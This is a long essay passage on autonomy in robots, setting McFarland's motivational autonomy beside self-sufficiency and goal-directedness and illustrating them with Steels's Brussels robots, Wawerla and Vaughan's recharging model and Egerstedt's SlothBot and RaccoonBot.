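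The vacuum cleaner does have a rudimentary motivation. When its battery runs low, it stops cleaning and drives to its dock, so its internal state affects what it does. But its owner can still start it, stop it or keep it out of the bedroom. The Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot that the Chinese company UBTech presented in July 2025, is much more capable. It can swap its own run-down battery for a charged one, so it can keep working without a person to recharge it. This brings it closer to self-sufficiency, but the people running the factory still decide what work it does.

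A robot that relies on its owner for fuel could be the reverse of the rover. Such a robot might roam a large garden and choose for itself whether to explore, map the paths or follow the birds. Its owner fills its tank every Sunday, whatever it has done that week. The robot would soon stop without her, but she may not know what it will do between refills or be able to change it.

In an extract from his book published on OUPblog, McFarland uses a thought experiment about a robotic sheepdog to consider cooperation as behaviour that might make an observer suspect mental abilities. A real dog's handler directs it with whistles, but has to know whether it is tired or too excited by the sheep to listen. The handler also relies on the dog's motivation, because a dog with no interest in chasing sheep would be useless. Knowing an agent's motivation can therefore make the agent easier to control. A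 hungry animal will follow food, and a Brussels robot low on charge will follow a blue lamp.

### Prediction and control

Few people would call a machine autonomous if it chose its movements at random, even though it would be hard to control. McFarland's definition excludes such a machine because it has no motivation. But designers can also add randomness to an agent that does have motivations. Cos and colleagues, for example, built a learning agent that made a fifth of its choices at random. If the random choices could include the highest-scoring of its three behaviours, someone who knew the scores could predict the agent's next choice about 87% of the time. If the designers raised the random share to half, that figure would drop to about 67%. The agent would be harder to control and so, if the definition is read literally, more autonomous, although it would probably look after its needs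 less well.

Making autonomy depend on what an outsider can find out causes a similar problem. The Brussels robots would have lost some autonomy when the laboratory began to read their internal states by radio, even though they drove around just as before, and encrypting the signal would have restored it. McFarland could reply that the obstacle to control has to lie in how the agent's motivation and cognition work together, which a radio signal does not affect. But he would then need to explain how an agent can resist control by someone who can read its internal states.

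One explanation is complexity. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, describes a program by Karl Sims that breeds pictures. It makes nineteen random variations on an image, the user picks one or two, and it produces the next generation from those. Sims could look up the formula behind any image, but he often couldn't say why it produced that image, or change it to get a particular effect. Boden adds that the only way to learn what some fully deterministic processes will do is to run them. Similarly, even a complete read-out of the state of an agent with many interacting needs might not tell an outsider how to steer it. The Brussels robots, with two motivations and six simple behaviour systems, were probably not complex enough for this.

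People who know each other well present the opposite difficulty. A woman may know that her husband will order the fish, but he is no less autonomous for that. She can predict his order without controlling it, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse without being able to change it. To control his order, she would need to know what would make him choose something else and be able to bring that about. McFarland's definition mentions only the knowledge, and it would be more plausible if the outsider also had to have the means to act on it. Otherwise, an observer with perfect information would deprive the agent of its autonomy even if the observer had no way to influence it.

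McFarland's definition still implies that a person lacks autonomy if a skilled manipulator has the knowledge and means to manipulate them, even if the manipulator never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes ideal autonomy as being authentic and free of manipulative influences, and on that view the person loses nothing until the manipulator acts. The comparison is not quite fair to McFarland, who was trying to describe animals and robots, but it shows that his concept is closer to being uncontrollable than to governing oneself.

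The encyclopedia also gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous as people but unable to control their smoking. A robot's autonomy could vary in the same way from one activity to another. An outsider with a bright lamp might control when a robot recharges without controlling what it does afterwards.

Motivational autonomy also depends on who the outsider is. The spectators who thought the Brussels robots were cooperating knew neither the program nor the battery levels, and could not have steered the robots reliably. Steels and his colleagues knew the program, could read the robots' internal states and could adjust the lamps. The robots therefore had some motivational autonomy relative to the spectators, but very little relative to the laboratory. It is doubtful whether they had cognition in McFarland's later sense, since their program used the two motivations only as weights.

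### Whether autonomy requires self-sufficiency

Wawerla separates the two concepts but argues that a robot must be self-sufficient to be highly autonomous. A robot that isn't self-sufficient depends on somebody else, such as a human operator, to refuel it. Whoever refuels it can control it, so it is less autonomous. Wawerla gives this as the reason for working on self-sufficiency first.

Luck and colleagues deny that an agent that depends on others is therefore controlled by them. In their view, an agent that generates its own goals remains autonomous when it needs help with one of them, and it may even adopt someone else's goal to further its own. A hospital patient, for example, relies on nurses for every meal but still decides whether to have an operation.

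Wawerla's argument works if the supplier can attach conditions to the supply. The owner of the garden robot refuels it every Sunday regardless of what it does, so the fuel has no effect on its choices. If she refuelled it only after it had mown the lawn, and the robot could learn this, she could get it to mow. She would lose most of this power if the robot could also get fuel from the neighbours.

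Even a supplier with a monopoly on something an agent needs may not be able to control the agent if it puts something else first. A prison controls a hunger striker's food, but it can't use the food to make the prisoner comply. A robot that follows the product rule is easier to coerce. Its energy deficit grows as its battery runs down, and if its work deficit doesn't grow as well and the charger's lamp is bright enough, the robot will eventually recharge. A supplier's control over an agent therefore depends on how the agent ranks its needs, which is a matter of its motivational autonomy.

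Self-sufficiency doesn't keep outsiders from interfering either. Someone who shades a solar panel or moves a charging station's lamp can influence a robot that has never relied on anyone to refuel it, as the experimenters in Brussels could by adjusting the lamps. Wawerla is right that a robot that finds its own energy escapes one common form of control, so self-sufficiency helps autonomy but isn't required for it.

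McFarland himself did not always separate motivational autonomy from self-sufficiency. *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (Kelly, Holland and colleagues, 1999), a paper he co-wrote on a robot predator, argues that most mobile robots are not truly autonomous because at some point they need people to supply them with energy, information or both. The project aimed to make robots as self-sufficient as animals in both energy and information. Including information usefully extends Wawerla's argument. An owner who supplies a robot's map could send it wherever she liked by marking a charger that isn't there, even if the robot alone decided when to recharge.

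### Self-maintenance and self-made laws

In 1995, Steels proposed a standard of self-maintenance for intelligent autonomous agents that does not involve outsiders. He also considered behaviour more intelligent if the agent could create and use representations, though he did not think these had to be formal expressions, like the sentences of a logic.

The Brussels robots meet the condition of self-maintenance to the extent that they kept themselves charged. But a robot with a single need, which never has to choose between needs, could also meet it, and so could a Mars rover that obeyed an order to park facing the sun. The condition describes something close to self-sufficiency, and meeting it is not evidence of motivational autonomy. The basic robots represented their needs as numbers that the designers had defined. The learning robot that Steels simulated a year later did somewhat better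 on representation, because it established its own links between its battery level and its behaviours.

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, argued that loose use of the word "autonomous" had deprived robotics of an important concept. In biology, philosophy, ethics and law, autonomy means making one's own laws, and it is closely related to having an identity. Smithers distinguished this from self-regulation. A thermostat regulates itself, but to a temperature that somebody else has set. The basic Brussels robots were self-regulating in the same way, because Steels had fixed how the battery level would change their attraction to the blue light. Smithers thought that the robots built until then lacked autonomy in the full sense.

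He also had a practical reason for wanting robots to make their own laws. The places where people live and work have a stable overall layout, but their details change constantly, so a robot there often meets situations it has never experienced. A designer cannot write a suitable rule for each situation in advance. This is a good argument for robots that learn, but it is less clear that learning amounts to making laws.

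The learning robot in Steels's simulation is a borderline case. The links it had established governed what it did, but Steels had supplied the rule for keeping or dropping them. One could require the robot to make that rule too, and then the rule for making that rule, and so on without end. People would also fail such a test, since nobody chooses the dispositions they are born with. Smithers's definition therefore needs a limit on how much of its own law an agent must make. Advocates of constitutive autonomy would set the limit by requiring that the agent produce and maintain itself, as a living cell does.

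Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, look instead at where an agent's capacities come from. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, for whom an agent's history affects whether it is autonomous, and argue that a robot's history as a product of engineering would undermine its autonomy even if it had all the capacities usually required for moral agency. The Brussels robots fail this test because they were engineered, however they behave. McFarland's definition doesn't consider an agent's history. If a freak accident produced an exact copy of an engineered robot, an outsider would find the two equally hard to control, so they would be equally autonomous under his definition.

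### Motivations that generate goals

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. They wrote their definitions in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software, and built them up in three stages:

- An *object* has attributes and a set of actions that it is capable of.
- An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about.
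- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can generate goals.

An agent's goal may belong to someone else. A coffee cup, for example, is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, and it becomes an object again when it no longer serves anyone's purpose. If all agents got their goals from other agents, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno give greed as an example of a motivation that could generate goals. Greed doesn't describe a particular state of the world, but it may generate the goal of robbing a bank.

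In their model, an agent's next actions depend on its goals, what it perceives and the environment:

actions = *f*(goals, perceptions, environment)

An autonomous agent's motivations determine the function *f*. If they change, the agent may act differently even though its goals and surroundings are the same. This resembles McFarland's reason for thinking that agents with changing needs are hard to control, but Luck and d'Inverno don't require outsiders to be ignorant of the motivations.

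Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a robot on a car production line that has motivations for achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars. It may generate the goal of recharging when its power is low, or of pausing when it is in danger of overheating. They consider the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

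But they define the robot's achievement as fitting tyres, the job the factory wants done. The designer has turned the factory's task into a motivation, so the robot counts as autonomous. Nobody has to order it to fit tyres, because it will do so whenever it is charged and cool enough. Similarly, a designer could make an irrigation controller autonomous by giving it a motivation to keep fields wet, from which it would generate the goal of watering a particular field. Luck and d'Inverno also do not specify how motivations generate goals, so their definition puts few limits on what can count as a motivation.

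The Brussels robots probably qualify, since they had two motivations, and Luck and d'Inverno allow a goal to be implicit in a robot's design. A stricter reader of the definition could object that the controller only changed the weights of two responses to light and never generated a goal.

Luck and colleagues link their account to Cristiano Castelfranchi, who used "motivational autonomy" to mean an agent's autonomy over its goals. McFarland uses the term differently. A robot could be autonomous in the sense of generating all its goals, yet do so by a rule printed in its manual. Anyone with the manual, a battery reading and control of the charger could then make it do a great deal.

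### Autonomy in degrees

For Luck and d'Inverno, an agent either is autonomous or isn't. Boden thinks autonomy has several dimensions and many gradations, which helps her reconcile two conflicting intuitions. One is that an agent is less autonomous if its surroundings determine what it does. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant whose winding path was just a series of reactions to obstacles, and the ant seems to have little control over where it goes. The other intuition, common among behaviour-based roboticists, is that an agent that follows a plan fixed in advance is a mere puppet.

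Boden's first dimension is how far an agent's response to its surroundings depends on inner mechanisms shaped partly by its own past. The Brussels robots had a modest degree of this, because their battery level depended on what they had been doing and changed how they responded to the blue light. But the battery level carried little information about the past. A robot that had driven a long way and one that had charged only briefly could reach the same level and would then respond to the light in the same way.

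The second dimension is how far the agent generated these mechanisms itself. Boden gives some credit for emergent behaviour. In a simulation of flocking, each bird follows three rules about its neighbours, and the flock divides around an obstacle and rejoins although no rule mentions a flock. Docking and ramming the lamps emerged in a similar way in Brussels. Steels did not have to program every behaviour, but this is weak evidence of motivational autonomy because he chose the two motivations and how much each would count.

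Boden's third dimension of autonomy is how far an agent can reflect on its inner mechanisms or selectively modify them. The basic Brussels robots could do neither, because a fixed formula set their weights according to the battery level. The learning version could modify its links, but it could not consider whether a high energy range was worth having. Boden doubts that we can learn much about conscious deliberation from insect-like robots, and she finds the older AI programs, which planned at several levels, more helpful. Few owners would want a robot night watchman that could reconsider whether guarding the building was worth the energy, although it would have more autonomy on this dimension than any of the Brussels robots.

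## Needs of the robot and tasks set by its owner

To work out whether guarding a building is worth the energy, a robot night watchman would have to measure both on one scale. Toda proposed such a scale for the Fungus Eater, his imaginary mining robot. As Wawerla explains, ore has an *absolute utility* proportional to its amount. Fungus has only an *induced utility*, which comes from the ore the robot can collect with the energy fungus provides.

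Suppose the robot uses one unit of energy per step and finds a lump of ore on every second step. If it is about to run out of energy, a fungus that yields three units is worth one and a half lumps of ore. If it already has enough energy to last to its final day, the same fungus is worth nothing. If the planet ran out of ore, neither the fungi nor the robot's survival would have any value.

### Telling a need from a task

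A robot needs energy because of how it is built, and without charge it stops, whatever its owner would prefer. An externally set task is different because a designer, owner or user decides what counts as success. If a can-collecting robot leaves cans on the floor, the robot does not break down, and its owner could decide that the cans no longer matter.

An observer often cannot tell from a robot's behavior whether it is meeting its own need or doing a task set by its owner. Suppose two robots both drive to a charger when their batteries fall to 20%. The designer of one judges it by how long it keeps running, while the owner of the other only counts the cans it collects. Someone watching them dock could not tell which was which. Docking can also be a task, if an owner orders a robot to be fully charged by eight in the morning. In Brussels, dimming the lamps looked like a task, but it served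 the robots' need for charge.

Removing all the cans might distinguish the two robots. If the can collector calculates the value of charge from the cans it could still collect, as Toda suggested for fungus, it has no reason to recharge in an empty room. But if its designer gave it a rule to recharge when its battery falls to one-fifth, it will keep docking until something breaks. The experiment shows what the controller calculates, but not why the designer included the rule.

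Animals have nothing that corresponds to the ore. Biologists judge what anything is worth to an animal, such as food, warmth or a safe den, by how much it adds to the animal's chances of surviving and leaving offspring.

### A robot in a market

In their 1993 book *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, McFarland and Thomas Bösser argue that the market provides the robot's counterpart to these standards. An owner invests in a robot only for the task it performs, so the robot must bring in at least as much as it costs, and manufacturers will stop making designs that don't. In this respect the owner acts like natural selection. Wawerla adopts this idea, judging robots by their economic success as a biologist would judge animals by their reproductive success.

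Animals and robots should both be economical, because an animal with a large brain or thick fur has to find more food, and a robot's buyer has to pay for every extra sensor. McFarland returned to this point in his 2008 book, noting that nobody would buy a robot night watchman that did not pay for itself.

The analogy between natural selection and the market works less well for survival. Natural selection cannot favour animals that die before they have helped to produce any young, their own or their relatives', but a market can favour robots that do not survive their task. If a cheap machine can inspect the inside of a burning building once before it melts, the manufacturer may sell thousands, and the design spreads because its copies are expendable. An owner can also change a robot's task overnight, for example by using a lawnmower as a guard, whereas the traits that natural selection favours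 change only over generations.

Pfeifer encountered the question of value when he built his own Fungus Eaters. The first was a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, with a neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and reach a goal. It could not sustain itself and had no need to eat fungus. "In fact there is no need for it to do anything", he remarked in a passage Wawerla quotes. The robot had a task of sorts, but failing at it had no consequences for the robot.

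Pfeifer's next Fungus Eater, a simulated one, had both a need and a task. It compared its energy level with the amount of ore it was collecting per unit of time. If the energy level was higher, it concentrated on ore, and otherwise on fungus. This keeps the two in some sort of balance, but one that depends on the units: the robot would eat far more often if the ore were measured in grams rather than kilograms.

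Wawerla found another gap in Toda's account, which gives the robot no reason to hurry. A kilogram of ore has the same utility whether the robot collects it now or sleeps first and collects it tomorrow. Pfeifer dealt with this by adding unemployment, so that the robot would lose its job if it collected ore more slowly than its owner required.

The threat of losing its job works only if the robot already has some standard by which that loss is bad. Suppose an unemployed robot also loses access to the fungi. It then mines in order to keep eating, rather than eating in order to keep mining as in Toda's scenario. An observer would see it alternate between mining and eating in either case.

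### When a robot should run flat

Wawerla and Vaughan gave the robot an incentive to work early by making work worth less the later it is done. A second of work is worth 1 if done now, β if done one second later, and β² if done two seconds later, where β is slightly below 1. People who send a robot to rescue trapped miners would want a low β. Geologists can wait an extra day or two for observations from Mars, so their β would be much closer to 1.

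Wawerla and Vaughan argue that a robot that travels between a charger and a work site has only two sensible times to stop working. One is when it has just enough energy left to reach the charger, because leaving earlier would delay work that is worth more now than later. The other is when its battery is empty, so that it spends the energy for the trip home on work and never moves again.

Wawerla and Vaughan's simulated robot charges at half the power it uses for working, and driving also uses half as much power as working. If the robot starts with an empty battery and charges for 370 seconds, it takes on enough energy for 185 seconds of work. If the trip takes 85 seconds each way, the two trips use as much energy as 85 seconds of work, which leaves enough for 100 seconds of work. The whole cycle takes 370 + 85 + 100 + 85 = 640 seconds.

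If the robot always goes back to recharge, each session of work starts 640 seconds after the previous one and is worth β⁶⁴⁰ times as much. Measured against the first session, all the later ones together are worth

β⁶⁴⁰ + β¹²⁸⁰ + β¹⁹²⁰ + … = β⁶⁴⁰ / (1 − β⁶⁴⁰)

If it runs flat instead, it gives up all of these. In return it can use the energy for the trip home, 85 seconds at half power, for another 42.5 seconds of work. The value of a stretch of work that lasts *s* seconds is proportional to 1 − βˢ, and the extra stretch begins 100 seconds after the first session did. Running flat is therefore at least as good as recharging when

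β¹⁰⁰(1 − β⁴²·⁵) / (1 − β¹⁰⁰) ≥ β⁶⁴⁰ / (1 − β⁶⁴⁰)

The following table gives both sides as multiples of the value of the first session.

| | β = 0.97 | β = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which work loses half its value | 23 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Extra work from running flat | 0.036 | 0.42 |
| All later sessions | 0.000000003 | 4.72 |
| Better choice | Run flat | Recharge |

At β = 0.97, the later sessions are worth almost nothing because they come so late, so even a small bonus outweighs them. At β = 0.9997, they are worth more than ten times the bonus. The two choices break even at about β = 0.9979, where work loses half its value for every five and a half minutes it is delayed. Because the discounting works the same way at every moment, if recharging is the better choice after the first session, it is the better choice after every session.

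Wawerla and Vaughan tested the model in a robot simulator, with one charger and one work site in an office-like building. They ran both policies with values of β from 0.985 to 0.9999, adjusting the charging time to suit each. Letting the battery run flat earned more when β was low, and recharging earned more when it was high. The two policies earned equal amounts at a β close to the calculated value, which was again 0.9979.

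They also asked how long the robot should charge. At β = 0.9997, the model's optimal charging time was 1,219 seconds for a robot that works in repeated cycles, and the best result in the simulation came at 1,170. For a job done only once, the figures were 2,873 and 2,880. Filling this battery from empty would take about 5,040 seconds, so the robot that works in cycles should leave the charger with its battery roughly a quarter full. Roboticists generally have their robots charge fully at every visit, which is safer but earns less in this case.

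One of Wawerla and Vaughan's published examples seems to contain a mistake. For a single job at β = 0.97, they give a best charging time of 86.6 seconds. With trips of 85 seconds, the robot would need 170 seconds of charging just to get there and back, and their formula gives about 197 seconds. The printed figure fits trips of 30 seconds. The mistake does not affect the comparison between letting the battery run out and recharging.

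The close agreement between model and simulation gives only limited support for the model, because the two share most of their assumptions. The simulated robot docked reliably, charged at a constant rate and knew how far it had to go. Its trips varied in length by up to six seconds, but little else varied. The simulation confirms that the algebra is right and that small delays do not invalidate the results, but real batteries charge more slowly as they fill, and chargers are sometimes occupied.

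The model also leaves out the cost of fetching or replacing a stranded robot. At β = 0.97, running the battery flat gains only 3.6% of the value of the first session, so the robot should come home if stranding it would cost the owner more than that. This would usually be true for the owner McFarland and Bösser describe, who has invested in the machine and might use it for another job next week, but not for a rescue team that can pick the robot up afterwards.

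### Self-preservation as a means

Adding the price of the robot makes its survival more valuable, but that value still comes from what the owner would lose. In Wawerla and Vaughan's model, the robot is rewarded only for work, not for how long it survives. At β = 0.9997, it finds its charger, keeps enough energy for the trip and could go on doing so indefinitely. It would look as concerned with staying alive as any of the Brussels robots. If its owner lowers β to 0.97, the same calculation leads it to work until it stops. Self-preservation can therefore be only a means to getting work done, even in a robot that is very good at it.

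Wawerla and Vaughan point out that the owner can use β to tune the robot's behaviour. By setting this number, the owner controls whether the robot ever puts its need for energy before its work. The robot therefore has almost no motivational autonomy relative to its owner in that choice, although it may be completely self-sufficient.

Selection does not favour a long life for its own sake, so indifference to lifespan is too simple a way to distinguish robots from animals, though it has been considered a key difference. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they swim upriver to spawn, use up their reserves on the journey and on breeding, and die soon afterwards, much like a robot that runs its battery flat while working. They differ from the robot in that their last effort produces their own young, whereas the robot's produces something for its owner.

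It also matters whether the agent does the calculation itself. An animal's hunger presumably evolved because eating helped its ancestors to reproduce, but a hungry animal does not have to work out how many offspring a meal will bring. Similarly, the designer of a robot that follows McFarland and Spier's product rule may have included the energy deficit only to get more work out of it, but the robot treats that deficit as a separate need and would go on recharging when there was no work left. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot has no separate need for energy in its program and always calculates the value of charge from the value of work.

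### Survival as a constraint

A later research programme gives survival priority over work without assigning survival a value. Magnus Egerstedt and colleagues, then at Georgia Tech, introduced it in *Robot ecology* (2018). The name recalls the Brussels ecosystem, and this programme also starts from the close connection between an organism and its habitat. It concerns robots that have to work for much longer than one battery charge lasts.

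Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, put the idea in a short formula. At every moment the robot chooses the movement *u* that solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*task‖² subject to survival ≥ 0

Here *u*task is the movement the task requires, and the quantity minimised is the squared difference between it and the robot's actual movement. When it is safe to do so, the robot follows the task exactly. Otherwise, it departs from the task as little as the constraint permits.

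Notomista (2023), in *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring*, gives the survival condition for energy as

*h* = energy left − reserve − energy needed to reach the charger ≥ 0

where the last term is a cautious upper estimate. Checking the condition only when *h* reached zero would be too late for a robot that was moving away at speed. The method, known as a *control barrier function*, therefore limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit gets tighter as *h* gets smaller.

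Suppose a robot uses half a unit of energy per second whatever it does, and that it should reserve two units for every metre between it and the charger. Its task is to drive away from the charger at half a metre per second. This reduces *h* by 1.5 units per second, half a unit because the battery drains and one because the trip back gets longer. Suppose also that *h* may fall by at most a tenth of its current value per second.

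| Margin *h* | Fastest permitted fall per second | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | Drives away at 0.5 m/s, as the task requires |
| 10 | 1 | Drives away at 0.25 m/s |
| 5 | 0.5 | Stands still |
| 2 | 0.2 | Drives back at 0.15 m/s |
| 0 | 0 | Drives back at 0.25 m/s |

The robot slows down, stops and turns round without a threshold for switching from working to recharging. On the last line it uses exactly the two units per metre allowed for the trip, so it arrives with its reserve untouched.

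The constraint alone would let the robot leave the charger as soon as it had a little energy to spare, and it would then dither much like Tyrrell's animal between food and water. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, added a second condition that pushes the charge towards its upper limit and carries more weight once charging has begun, so the robot stays until its battery is full. They wanted this partly to protect the battery and partly because a few long visits take less time away from the task than many short ones. Wawerla and Vaughan recommended the opposite, and their robot left early because its work was losing value.

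Notomista argues that constraints are easier to combine than objectives, because nobody knows whether to add objectives, multiply them or combine them some other way, whereas a robot can simply satisfy all its constraints together. The disagreements over how to weigh needs in animals and robots support the claim about objectives. But a robot can satisfy all its constraints only if they are compatible. If it has to watch a distant corner continuously and also return to its charger, no movement satisfies both. Notomista and Egerstedt resolve such conflicts only by ranking survival above the task in advance. They make survival a hard constraint and the task a soft one, which the robot may violate with a penalty.

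In their 2018 paper, they went further and removed the task from the quantity to be minimised. The robot minimises its own effort, ‖*u*‖², subject to one constraint for survival and another for the task, so it does nothing unless a constraint requires it to move. Pfeifer regarded having no need to do anything as a defect in his robot, whereas here the designers start from it.

The mathematical guarantee that the battery never runs out depends on the robot continuing to work as the model assumes. In a simulation for *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022), Notomista had six robots spread out over an area and keep a formation, with six charging stations available, and made two of the robots break down during the run. Five robots stayed above their minimum energy throughout. The sixth broke down away from its station and could not get back.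 The constraints also regularly made healthy robots leave their tasks to recharge.

A robot built on this formula would never drain its battery to finish a rescue, however valuable those last seconds of work were. Its control system puts survival first, while Wawerla and Vaughan's ranks it below work or gives it no weight. But putting survival first still serves the owner, who wants measurements for months or years and would get none from a robot that has stopped working. A robot's priorities are therefore a poor guide to what its designers ultimately value.

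### Thirteen months in the trees

The best-known robot from this programme is SlothBot, which hung from a 100-foot cable in the Atlanta Botanical Garden and measured temperature, weather and carbon dioxide. According to Georgia Tech (2021), Egerstedt's team installed it in May 2020, hoping it would last a few months, and took it down after thirteen months. It moved slowly, and only when it had to reach a sunny spot to recharge its batteries.

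SlothBot crept along its cable only to reach sunlight. Egerstedt's team had put it there to collect data, which it could do from anywhere on the cable, so its need for energy hardly competed with its task. This made its problem much easier than that of the can collector, which has to stop working to charge.

Egerstedt said that SlothBot had lived for more than a year "on its own, among the elements". This seems fair for its need for energy, but it depended on people for maintenance and repair. Students lowered it from the cable for about an hour every week to check the motors and batteries. In December it shut down and did not restart until Carmen Jimenez, a doctoral student, removed faulty capacitors and rebuilt its circuits. Without her, the deployment would have ended after about seven months.

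SlothBot's thirteen months are also weak evidence for the constraint formula in particular. Solar panels, a sheltered cable and very little movement would help any controller, and the team did not hang a second robot with a different controller nearby for comparison. According to Notomista's slides, the top level of the third version's software uses timers and battery checks. The robot monitors for a set time, then sleeps if it has enough charge and shuts down if it doesn't.

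SlothBot's successor, described in *RaccoonBot* (Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt, 2025), looks for sunlight more systematically. It stores the highest solar power it has measured on its wire and the location of that measurement, and starts a new search when the power drops more than 20% below that figure. During the search, it moves a step, waits for the reading to stabilize, and chooses its next direction by whether the power rose or fell, taking smaller and smaller steps until it settles on the best place. It doesn't search if the panel produces less than 0.05 watts, because even tree shade in daytime gives about 0.07 watts and a lower reading means there is no sun to find.

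RaccoonBot also has a worm gear that locks when the power fails, so the robot doesn't slide down the wire when its battery is empty. Mendez-Flores and colleagues report short outdoor tests in which it travelled back and forth at least ten times, held on while the experimenters swung the rope, and climbed a 40-degree slope. These tests established that the mechanism works outdoors, but not that RaccoonBot could get through a winter as SlothBot did. UCI's *Inspirations from Nature* (2025) shows both robots at Egerstedt's current laboratory in Irvine, California.

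## Whether motivational autonomy is a higher grade of purpose

RaccoonBot looks for sunlight because its battery is running down. A delivery robot looks for an address because somebody typed it in. It is tempting to call RaccoonBot the more purposive of the two, since it is after something it needs itself. The reasoning behind this intuition goes roughly as follows:

1. Purposive behaviour has a standard of success, so it can go well or badly.
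2. When a robot carries out an externally set task, the standard belongs to somebody else.
3. When a self-sufficient robot looks after its needs, the standard is the robot's own continued working.
4. Behaviour is more fully purposive if its standard of success is the agent's own.
5. Therefore, motivational autonomy is a higher grade of purpose than carrying out an externally set task.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, but its premises have defenders.

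### Who holds the premises

Almost everyone accepts that purposive behaviour has a standard of success. It would make no sense to say that a robot was trying to reach its charger if nothing counted as failing to reach it.

*A Matter of Time* (2026), which sets out a theory of agency, draws a contrast much like the one between premises 2 and 3. An outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas an "autonomous organization" is a network of processes that maintains itself. Its most basic goal is to remain in existence, and its continued existence defines success or failure. But this theory is about constitutive autonomy, which requires a system to produce its own parts, and a robot that recharges itself does not make its own battery or motors. For robots, the closest support comes from Steels, who called self-sustenance the primary goal of an autonomous agent.

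Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) come close to the fourth premise. They argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within pre-programmed objectives. But they also expect a fully autonomous agent to reflect critically on itself. The Brussels robots would meet neither condition, because Steels programmed their motivations too. So the argument supports the idea that a borrowed standard is a shortcoming, but not that a robot overcomes it by having to keep its battery charged.

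Not all of this argument is McFarland's. He defined autonomy by whether an outsider can control the agent, not by how purposive it is. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues debated the significance of goal-directed and intentional behaviour. McFarland took the most sceptical position, questioning whether scientists who study animal behaviour need either concept.

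The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. The third premise is about self-sufficiency, but the conclusion is about motivational autonomy, and the Mars rovers were self-sufficient without being motivationally autonomous. The conclusion follows only for a robot that acts on its own needs and whose priorities no outsider controls.

### How Mayr and McFarland graded goals

Biologists were grading goal-directed behaviour long before the Brussels experiments. In a 1988 book, excerpted in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished processes that merely run to an end from processes that follow a program. He called the first kind *teleomatic*. Examples are a rock falling to the bottom of a well and a red-hot piece of iron cooling to the temperature of its surroundings. Such processes follow from natural laws,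 and they stop when the potential runs out or something gets in the way.

A *teleonomic* process, by contrast, "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Mayr's examples include a bird starting its migration and an insect choosing a host plant. The largely genetic program already specifies the end point, so a future event does not have to cause a present one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, adds that Mayr later reserved the word "purposive" for behaviour in which an animal mentally represents its goal and acts to attain it. Mayr thought many mammals and birds behave this way.

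McFarland distinguished three kinds of system in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a reader's blog post about the book, summarises them as follows:

- A *goal-achieving* system recognises when it has reached a goal state, though the recognition may be only implicit. An example is a flower that opens in the sun.
- A *goal-seeking* system moves towards a goal state without recognising that it is doing so, like a marble that circles in a bowl and settles at the bottom.
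- A *goal-directed* system has a representation of the goal state, which guides its behaviour. The examples are a thermostat and a person making plans.

The two gradings do not match exactly. McFarland classes the marble as goal-seeking, but by Mayr's definition its motion is only teleomatic. Okasha explains that the philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition to his definition of goal-directedness to exclude a marble in a bowl.

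But both gradings rank systems by how they guide their behaviour, not by where their standards of success come from. A thermostat is in McFarland's most demanding category even though a householder chose the temperature. Mayr considered a program's history "completely irrelevant" to whether a process is teleonomic. The program could come from a lucky mutation, gradual selection or individual learning.

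Mayr criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues, who in 1943 had treated negative feedback as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. He objected that the person who sets a thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and that the naval officer who fires a torpedo determines which ship it will chase. Feedback, he argued, only makes the pursuit more precise. His point was that goal-directedness depends on whatever initiates the behaviour, not that a machine's goals really belong to people. He thought an animal acting on its genetic program was no more and no less purposive than a suitably programmed computer.

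Nagel's definition also leaves out where the standard comes from. His two conditions were *plasticity*, the ability to reach a goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, the ability to stay on course despite disturbances. His example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. The Brussels robots seem to meet both conditions when they dock, and so does a delivery robot that finds a way round a closed bridge.

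### Four robots

A robot's guidance and its standard can therefore vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | The standard is the robot's own continued working | Somebody else sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **No explicit goal** | Brussels robot | Simple light-follower |
| **Explicit goal** | Robot that plans its recharging | Planner that delivers parcels |

Suppose the light-follower is a luggage trolley that steers towards a lamp on a porter's belt. It stores no destination, and it succeeds if the luggage arrives where the hotel wants it. The parcel planner stores an address, plans a route and changes it if a street is closed. The robot that plans its recharging stores the charger's location and a target charge, such as 80%, and works out when it has to leave. This robot belongs in the left-hand column only if it recharges to keep itself going. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot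 plans its recharging solely to get more work done, so it belongs with the parcel planner.

The line between the two rows is not sharp. The Brussels robot does not represent being at the charging station, but its *EnergyDebt* registers a lack of charge much as a thermostat registers a lack of heat. If a thermostat counts as goal-directed, the robot may too, at least with respect to its charge.

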